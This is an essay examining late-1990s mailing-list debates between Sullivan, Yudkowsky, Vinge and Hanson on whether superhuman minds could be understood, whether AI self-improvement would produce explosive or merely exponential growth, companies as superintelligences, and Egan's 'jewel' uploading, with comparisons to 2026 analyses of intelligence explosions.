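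This objection is weaker than "flat wrong" suggests, because Sullivan had already granted the main point. In his 1996 message he made an exception for ideas too big for human memory, and he repeated it in July 1998. He regarded such a gap as a difference of degree, like the four-thousandfold difference in memory between a small computer and a large one. Yudkowsky's ratio of states to synapses is not much larger, although the units are too different for an exact comparison. Yudkowsky added a reason why more paper would not close the gap. Paper can store the parts, but the person's brain still has to grasp how they fit together.

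The admission still weakens Sullivan's thesis. If some ideas are too big for a human memory, then a human and a mind with a bigger memory do not share the same area of comprehensibility. Either the thesis has a large exception, or "comprehend" means only "carry out with unlimited paper".

The bigger mind also may not gain much in Yudkowsky's example. People often understand something complicated by finding a simpler description that explains it. By stipulation, no much shorter program produces the same output as this one, so a Power might hold the whole table in its memory and still find no simpler description of it.

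Yudkowsky himself doubted that a real superintelligence would deal in programs of that size, and his better argument concerns short ones. A clever enough mind might write a program so dense that a human could memorise every line and still not understand what it did. If too many properties interact on too many levels, even a few dozen components might be too much. The rule that halves even numbers and triples odd ones before adding one is a mild example. A child can apply it, but mathematicians in 1998 did not know whether every starting number eventually reaches 1. (This does not show that a Power would know, of course.)

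Yudkowsky also thought simulation would not help, because understanding something takes particular mental processes as well as a representation of it. Someone could train a dog to push the symbols of a Turing machine around, and the dog would learn nothing about the program. He thought that if he simulated all of another person's neurons by hand, he would probably never glimpse that person's high-level thoughts. Sullivan had skipped this step from simulating something to understanding it in 1996, and the omission remains the most serious objection to his argument. A human is much better able than a dog to ask what the symbols mean and look for patterns in them. But then understanding depends on the human's ability to find patterns, and the theory of universal machines does not establish how far that ability reaches.

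At the end of the discussion, Yudkowsky conceded that even if superintelligences were too complex for humans to follow, the behaviour humans observed might fit a few simple rules that anyone could understand. He "might even bet" on this. The questions that mattered most to people, such as whether a superintelligence valued them, seemed to him to have yes-or-no answers.

### Keeping up with a practical singularity

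Sullivan's colloquium comment mostly repeated his 1996 message. One addition concerned the Perceptual Transcend, a term he now admitted he had taken from Yudkowsky and used in his own way. He meant a being that found humanity's most advanced theorems obvious because its makers had wired them in. Researchers suspected that people find the number line obvious because they have a row of neurons laid out like one. Sullivan thought dogs probably have such a row too, but cannot think about numbers beyond those in their brains. Humans can, and they have worked out a theory of infinite numbers without any neurons for the purpose. He therefore found a Power with an instinctive grasp of those numbers "rather philosophically unprofound".

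This argument is better than the one from emulation because it rests on something people have actually understood despite having no intuition for it. But it covers only ideas that humans have already reached, and Yudkowsky's Powers were supposed to go beyond those.

Sullivan also added a passage headed "Extension". Nielsen, who read the essay in July, described it as concluding with the thesis, so Sullivan may have written the Extension for the colloquium. In it, Sullivan allowed for a "practical singularity" in which much faster minds swamp everyone else, but thought this might largely be a matter of perspective, since progress looks bewildering to anyone who stands still. His extreme example was a chimpanzee whose species is dying out because of Cro-Magnon humans much weaker than itself, and a closer one was a group of isolated hunter-gatherers meeting an industrial society.

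Sullivan took the Singularity's advocates to claim that even the people causing the change, and those eagerly following every development, would be unable to follow it as it happened. He found this "unsupported and implausible". One could say that those people would be the Singularity, but he thought the rest of humanity could come along too, possibly after an "educational transcend". He had learned algebra at ten and calculus at thirteen without feeling especially gifted. He also remembered with horror the school years in which his history lessons went from Mesopotamia to the First World War, ran out of time and started over the next autumn.

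The Extension is a stronger claim than the thesis. The thesis assumes a human has as much time as necessary, but following events as they happen requires keeping pace with them. The theory of universal machines ignores speed, so it doesn't support this stronger claim. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human's would do nearly three years of thinking in a day, and nobody could read three years' work every day. People might keep up with the main ideas through summaries. They might also speed up their own minds, but then they would no longer be following as ordinary humans. Vinge agreed in September that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon that was always some way ahead. But he doubted that "us" would still be the right word, and compared the change to an embryo becoming a child.

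Sullivan (2005) made a weaker claim in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a message to a Usenet discussion group. He still distinguished a posthuman world that is hard to predict from one that is impossible to understand, but he now wrote that people might understand such a world "even if not quickly enough to keep up". He also still appealed to Turing-completeness against the comparison with dogs. He argued that dogs are not much good at understanding one another either, in the human sense of "understanding", so their failure to understand people is little evidence of how complex people are.

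### Vinge's replies

Vinge replied to Sullivan, without discussing Turing machines, that he did not expect superhumans to work out first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers. Sullivan had singled out the first, explaining why anything exists, as the most extravagant power Yudkowsky expected. Vinge put such feats in a different category from the progress he had in mind, although Greg Egan's science fiction had persuaded him that they were not starkly impossible. He wondered whether his own optimism was "homey and conservative" by comparison.

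Vinge went further in his reply to Hanson, who had made much the same case as Sullivan. Hanson had argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, and that any mind that can should be able to understand much more capable minds in general terms. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible.

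On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind. People are conscious of only a small part of what goes on in their heads, and ideas often come to them without their knowing how. Vinge imagined a creature with extraordinarily good intuition, whose unconscious parts sorted and compared vast amounts of information and passed the results to a part that made the decisions. A human might find that part fairly easy to talk to, but it might not be able to explain where its best ideas came from, so most of the superhuman's thinking might remain obscure.

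People might likewise understand a result without understanding the mind that found it. Suppose a machine proved a long-standing conjecture, and mathematicians understood the proof but nobody could explain how the machine had found it. The proof would support Sullivan, but only in one case and in a field that humans had built. Other results might have no explanation short enough for anyone to follow. The failure to explain how the machine found the proof would not refute him either, because an explanation might still be possible and Sullivan set no time limit. People already understand one another without a complete account of the human brain.

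## Sullivan on explosive growth, companies and uploading

On 18 September 1998, near the end of the list's discussion of Vinge, Hanson quoted Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity* as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Sullivan and Yudkowsky both replied that afternoon, and Hanson included the exchange in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998).

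### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky started from Moore's law, which he took to mean that computer performance doubles every couple of years. At that rate he expected computers to match human minds around 2035. If computers then do some of the research that makes computers faster, each doubling also doubles the speed of those researchers. The first doubling takes two years. The second requires another two years of work, but the researchers are now twice as fast, so it takes one calendar year. The third takes six months, and so on.

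The doubling times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time and computing power goes to infinity. Yudkowsky called this projection "fairly pessimistic" because only the speed of thought improves, not its quality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an analysis from the research group Forethought, credits the same model to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

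Exponential growth is much less extreme than explosive growth, because its doubling time stays constant. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but as a blog post from CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out, its owner will never experience a "wealth explosion". Growth is explosive if the doubling time shrinks so fast that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero isn't always enough. If the doublings took 2 years, then 1, ⅔, ½, ⅖ and so on, the first hundred would take about ten years, but the total time would grow without limit, so the curve would never reach infinity.

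Sullivan replied to Hanson's message within two hours. He objected first to Yudkowsky's description of past progress as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Chip designers already used programs to help lay out and simulate chips, which he considered a big enhancement. An engineer uses chip C0 to design the faster C1, which helps with the faster C2, and so on. He doubted that engineers could build then-current chips in two years without the earlier ones. They might not manage it at all if the design of Intel's Pentium Pro was too complex for a human to keep track of, even with lots of paper.

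Yudkowsky had dismissed existing computers as a negligible share of the intelligence on the planet. Sullivan thought this comparison was misleading, because most human intelligence goes into the overhead of being human, such as seeing, hearing, dealing with office politics and throwing paper into a wastebasket. He wanted instead to compare the thought an Intel engineer can devote to chip design with the power of the chip the engineer is using, but he did not know how.

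He also offered a crude model of how tools had changed thinking. An unaided brain comes up with possibilities, evaluates them and remembers them. Paper took over some of the remembering and computers some of the evaluating, which freed the brain to have ideas. "The next step is obvious," he wrote, presumably meaning that machines would have the ideas too. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why."

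This is a good objection to the argument Hanson quoted. If computers have been helping to design computers for decades, the two-year doubling time already includes their help, and anyone who expects an explosion has to explain what will change. Yudkowsky could answer that humans had been involved in the design all along, and that Sullivan's obvious next step would remove them.

The effect of removing them depends on how much slow work remains. Sullivan gave no numbers, so the following example uses invented ones. Suppose one year of the original two-year doubling time is human work that never speeds up, and computers do the rest, taking half as long after each doubling. The doublings then take 2 years, 1½, 1¼, 1⅛ and so on. The doubling time never falls below one year, and ten doublings take about twelve years, compared with just under four in Yudkowsky's model. In the long run, growth is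 exponential at twice the original rate.

The slow work might be building a factory or waiting for an experiment to finish, so it need not be human. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* compares the effect to the neck of a bottle, which limits how fast the liquid can leave. But exponential growth can still be very fast. If the slow work took only a week, computing power could double about fifty times a year, multiplying it by roughly a quadrillion.

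### Hanson's objections and Yudkowsky's answer

Hanson could not tell whether Yudkowsky meant that the pace of hardware progress depends on the computing power of all humanity, including machines, or only on the part devoted to hardware research. He thought history contradicted both versions. For most of history the population grew while computer hardware did not improve, and since 1930 the population had tripled without a matching change in the doubling time. The number of hardware researchers had also grown over the previous half-century, but the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion. Nobody would expect the doubling time to halve if the industry hired twice as many researchers the next year.

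Some of these comparisons are unfair to Yudkowsky's model, in which researchers get faster but their number doesn't grow. One engineer working at double speed avoids the duplicated work and waiting that can slow two engineers down. Hanson's evidence still shows that extra effort had not produced proportionally faster progress.

About an hour after Sullivan's message, Yudkowsky answered Hanson and stopped defending the model as a realistic scenario. He said he had meant it only as an introduction to explosive growth, and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as people. He still regarded it as a minimum case, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence itself. He also still argued that once technology can enhance intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how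 far progress has already gone, and that such positive feedback tends to push things to "unreasonable" extremes.

This does not answer Sullivan's question, because Yudkowsky needed a reason to expect faster than exponential growth. A savings account also grows by positive feedback, since the interest depends on the balance, but its growth is only exponential.

Yudkowsky had a better argument in *Singularity Analysis*, where he considered an AI that rewrites its own program. Its hardware stays the same at first, so it does not have to wait for new chips. A more intelligent program can make itself more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. The outcome depends on the size of successive gains. If a gain of 10 units leads to one of 5, then 2½ and so on, the total never exceeds 20 and the AI gets stuck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process continues. Yudkowsky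 expected the AI to get stuck until it understood its own architecture and then to shoot past the human level. He thought it might instead stop at about the human level, but for no more than ten years.

Sullivan's chip example does not apply to this loop, because each new chip requires a factory and a new program does not. But in 2005 he raised an objection that does apply, arguing that smarter beings would probably be more complex too, so they might need all their extra intelligence to achieve a similar improvement the next time. Intelligence would then rise in a straight line. He left it to his readers to decide whether this would be any less "worldshaking". Another participant, Justin Fang, gave the hardware example of Rock's law, which holds that the price of a chip factory doubles every four years. Neither Sullivan nor Fang showed that the difficulty of improving an AI would rise as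 fast as its ability, but Yudkowsky had not shown that it would rise more slowly.

### Nanotechnology and sudden jumps

Yudkowsky told Hanson that with as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a transhuman AI within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. Ordinary factories could hardly change the world in an hour, and his timetable relied partly on the nanotechnology Drexler had proposed, in which tiny machines would build things molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky admitted that he had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and trusted Drexler's conclusions.

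In a message of 25 September, Sullivan said that he had not yet read Drexler's work, but that most chemists he knew laughed at it. He defaulted to neutrality because Drexler might have some nice equations, while the chemists had "actual experience with reaction chemistry". By 2005 he was sceptical of this kind of nanotechnology and of claims that a singularity would be extremely fast.

Yudkowsky had also argued that intuitions about gradual change are unreliable because the universe contains many sudden events, such as supernovas and computer crashes. Sullivan replied that these are big, simple and destructive, whereas the Singularity is supposed to be a sudden increase in complexity. The nearest precedents he could think of were crystallisation and the spread of bacteria through the early oceans, and he was not sure either counted. He proposed judging how sudden a change is from the viewpoint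 of the level just below the new one. The rise of *Homo sapiens* was brief in geological time but not very sudden for other large mammals, and he noted that African and Eurasian animals had coped with it for a long while. He wrote that "Robin and I say 'Yeah, right'" to claims that self-improving AI would look like a sudden break even to literate humans with corporations.

Sullivan's choice of continents makes the precedent look better than it is. In the Americas and Australia, most of the largest animals died out after humans arrived, although a changing climate may have contributed. Humans had developed gradually elsewhere, but they were new to those animals. His argument is better evidence that complex things develop gradually than that everyone affected will have time to adjust.

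### The growth argument in 2026

AI researchers now use AI models to help build the next models, much as Sullivan's engineers used one chip to design the next. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If each round must take at least some minimum time, growth may be faster than exponential, but it will never reach infinity, no matter how much each round adds. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity at a finite date, even though it looks like the start of an explosion.

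An AI can revise the software tools around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months and developing a new way to print chips can take decades. It is therefore highly unlikely, according to the Forethought analysis, that all the necessary steps could become arbitrarily short. The analysis describes a plausible course in which growth speeds up while machines take over the research, settles into a much faster exponential and eventually levels off. Sullivan expected something close to this, but without the acceleration in the middle. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, which is dangerous enough according to the analysis.

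METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, these lengths have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. Faster-than-exponential growth would count somewhat against Sullivan, but task length is a poor measure of an intelligence explosion. It could become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task tested, even if the model still lacked other abilities.

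Leading AI companies both hope and fear that handing more of their research to AI will radically speed up progress. Even if it does, a few years of measurements cannot show whether Sullivan or Yudkowsky is right, because an explosion depends on whether the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter.

### Companies as superintelligences

Sullivan also argued that superhuman intelligence was nothing new. In a message of 13 September titled "Singularity: been there, done that", he borrowed a comparison from Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In the novel, civilisations in the High Beyond can make things that civilisations in lower zones cannot, even if they understand them, because the physics of the High Beyond permits more complex organisation. Sullivan thought the West, in which he included Japan, had a similar advantage over the rest of the world. Its people were much like people elsewhere,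 but widespread literacy, secure property, reliable contracts, general trust and a working price system let them organise better.

He called the result the "Great Market", an ocean of minds that exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. People in it form huge structures for a purpose and dissolve them afterwards. They had done so to fight the Second World War and to send astronauts to the Moon, and in 1998 Motorola and other companies were doing it to build the Iridium satellite network. A chief executive has an ordinary human consciousness but makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of earlier thinking by other people. Sullivan admitted that such a system can still be stupid if the executive is stupid or gets wrong data. (Iridium went bankrupt the following year.)

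The idea was not entirely new. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said that this version of the singularity happened centuries ago. The idea fits badly with Sullivan's comprehensibility thesis. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and he concluded that firms could produce things "our minds aren't big enough to grasp". His remark about the Pentium Pro supports the same conclusion. Sullivan could reply that a person with unlimited time might still understand each part, or that many people together understand the whole. The second reply would change the thesis from a claim about individuals to one about groups.

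Sullivan then asked what would happen if people could link their brains directly. He thought this would be revolutionary for individuals, and might redefine or abolish what it means to be human, but he expected little change above that level. Training would cost less, organisations could find exactly the thinker they needed, and people might be more honest because they had less individual self-interest, but the type of process would be the same. Even if human beings dissolved into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", an economist might see only a modest increase in national output.

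This is plausible if the same people just think together more efficiently, but much less plausible for minds that run on computers. A company can put a thousand engineers on a problem, but they cannot do a thousand years of thinking in one year if every step depends on the one before. To get another first-rate engineer, it must find someone who has spent decades growing up and studying, whereas the owner of a trained computer mind could copy it as fast as hardware became available. Companies can reorganise themselves, as Sullivan emphasised, but they cannot give their employees better brains. Yudkowsky used the example of six billion people who know a trillion words between them but have never thought of the concept of a letter. An AI that had heard only a hundred words but had formed that concept would understand something they had all missed.

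Copying would also affect the economy. Earlier in September, Finney had suggested that computers would do most of the world's thinking within a few decades. Hanson replied that if total computing power was what mattered, the economy would double perhaps every two years at the existing rate of growth in computing. That is about 40% growth a year, but Hanson was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He had sided with Sullivan against the idea of a sudden jump. Later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicted a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought machines with human-level intelligence could cause it.

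### Egan's jewel

Computer minds might also come from uploading, moving or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Sullivan took the idea seriously. In November 1997 he compared science-fiction writers who ignored such technology to a Victorian who wrote about a British Empire on Mars and overlooked Thomas Edison. But he scoffed at stories in which somebody simply writes a program that expresses a human mind.

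Sullivan (1997), in *neurochip; LIT*, described a method of uploading that he had just found in Greg Egan's story collection *Axiomatic*. The usual proposals were to scan the brain or replace its neurons one at a time. In Egan's method, doctors implant an artificial neural network, the "jewel", in a child's head. The jewel receives the same input as the brain, and a "teacher" corrects it whenever its output differs from the brain's. After many years it behaves just like the person, and a surgeon can scrape out the brain and put the jewel in control.

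Sullivan was not sure this would be easier than scanning. The jewel would have to fit a human mind into something much smaller than a brain, and use far less power to avoid boiling the brain beside it. Much of the brain's activity is internal, and anyone who could measure all of it might be able to scan the brain directly. But he thought if the jewel matched everything a person said and did for ten years, one might presume it was similar inside.

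A list member named Mark disagreed, in a message that Sandberg quoted. He would accept a computer that duplicated his brain and acted like him, but he saw no reason why the inside of the jewel should resemble his own mind. He therefore expected it to stop acting like him once the corrections ended. Sullivan replied, "What the hell else would it resemble?" He argued that the person and the jewel were both plastic neural networks, meaning networks that change as they learn. They had received the same input, and after twenty years they gave the same output. The jewel had probably started with a different structure, but that structure could change.

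Twenty years of matching behaviour is strong evidence that the jewel would keep acting like the person in familiar situations. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside, because differently organised networks can match on every input tried so far and still differ on a new one. Small errors might also build up once the teacher was gone. Doctors could test for this by switching off the corrections for a year while the brain was still there to compare.

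Such a test would not show whether the jewel was conscious or whether the person would survive the operation. Sandberg recommended Egan's story "Learning to Be Me" and later said it was about whether one would dare to switch over. Its narrator discovers that he is the jewel, not the brain, after the "teacher" that keeps the two matched fails and they begin to diverge. Sullivan had defended only the claim that the copy would be like the original, which does not settle whether they are the same person.

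Sullivan briefly returned to uploading in 2005, grouping it with biological immortality and the genetic selection of more intelligent children. He thought all three followed from taking materialism seriously, since it meant bodies and brains were machines people could "take apart, understand, improve, and perhaps copy".
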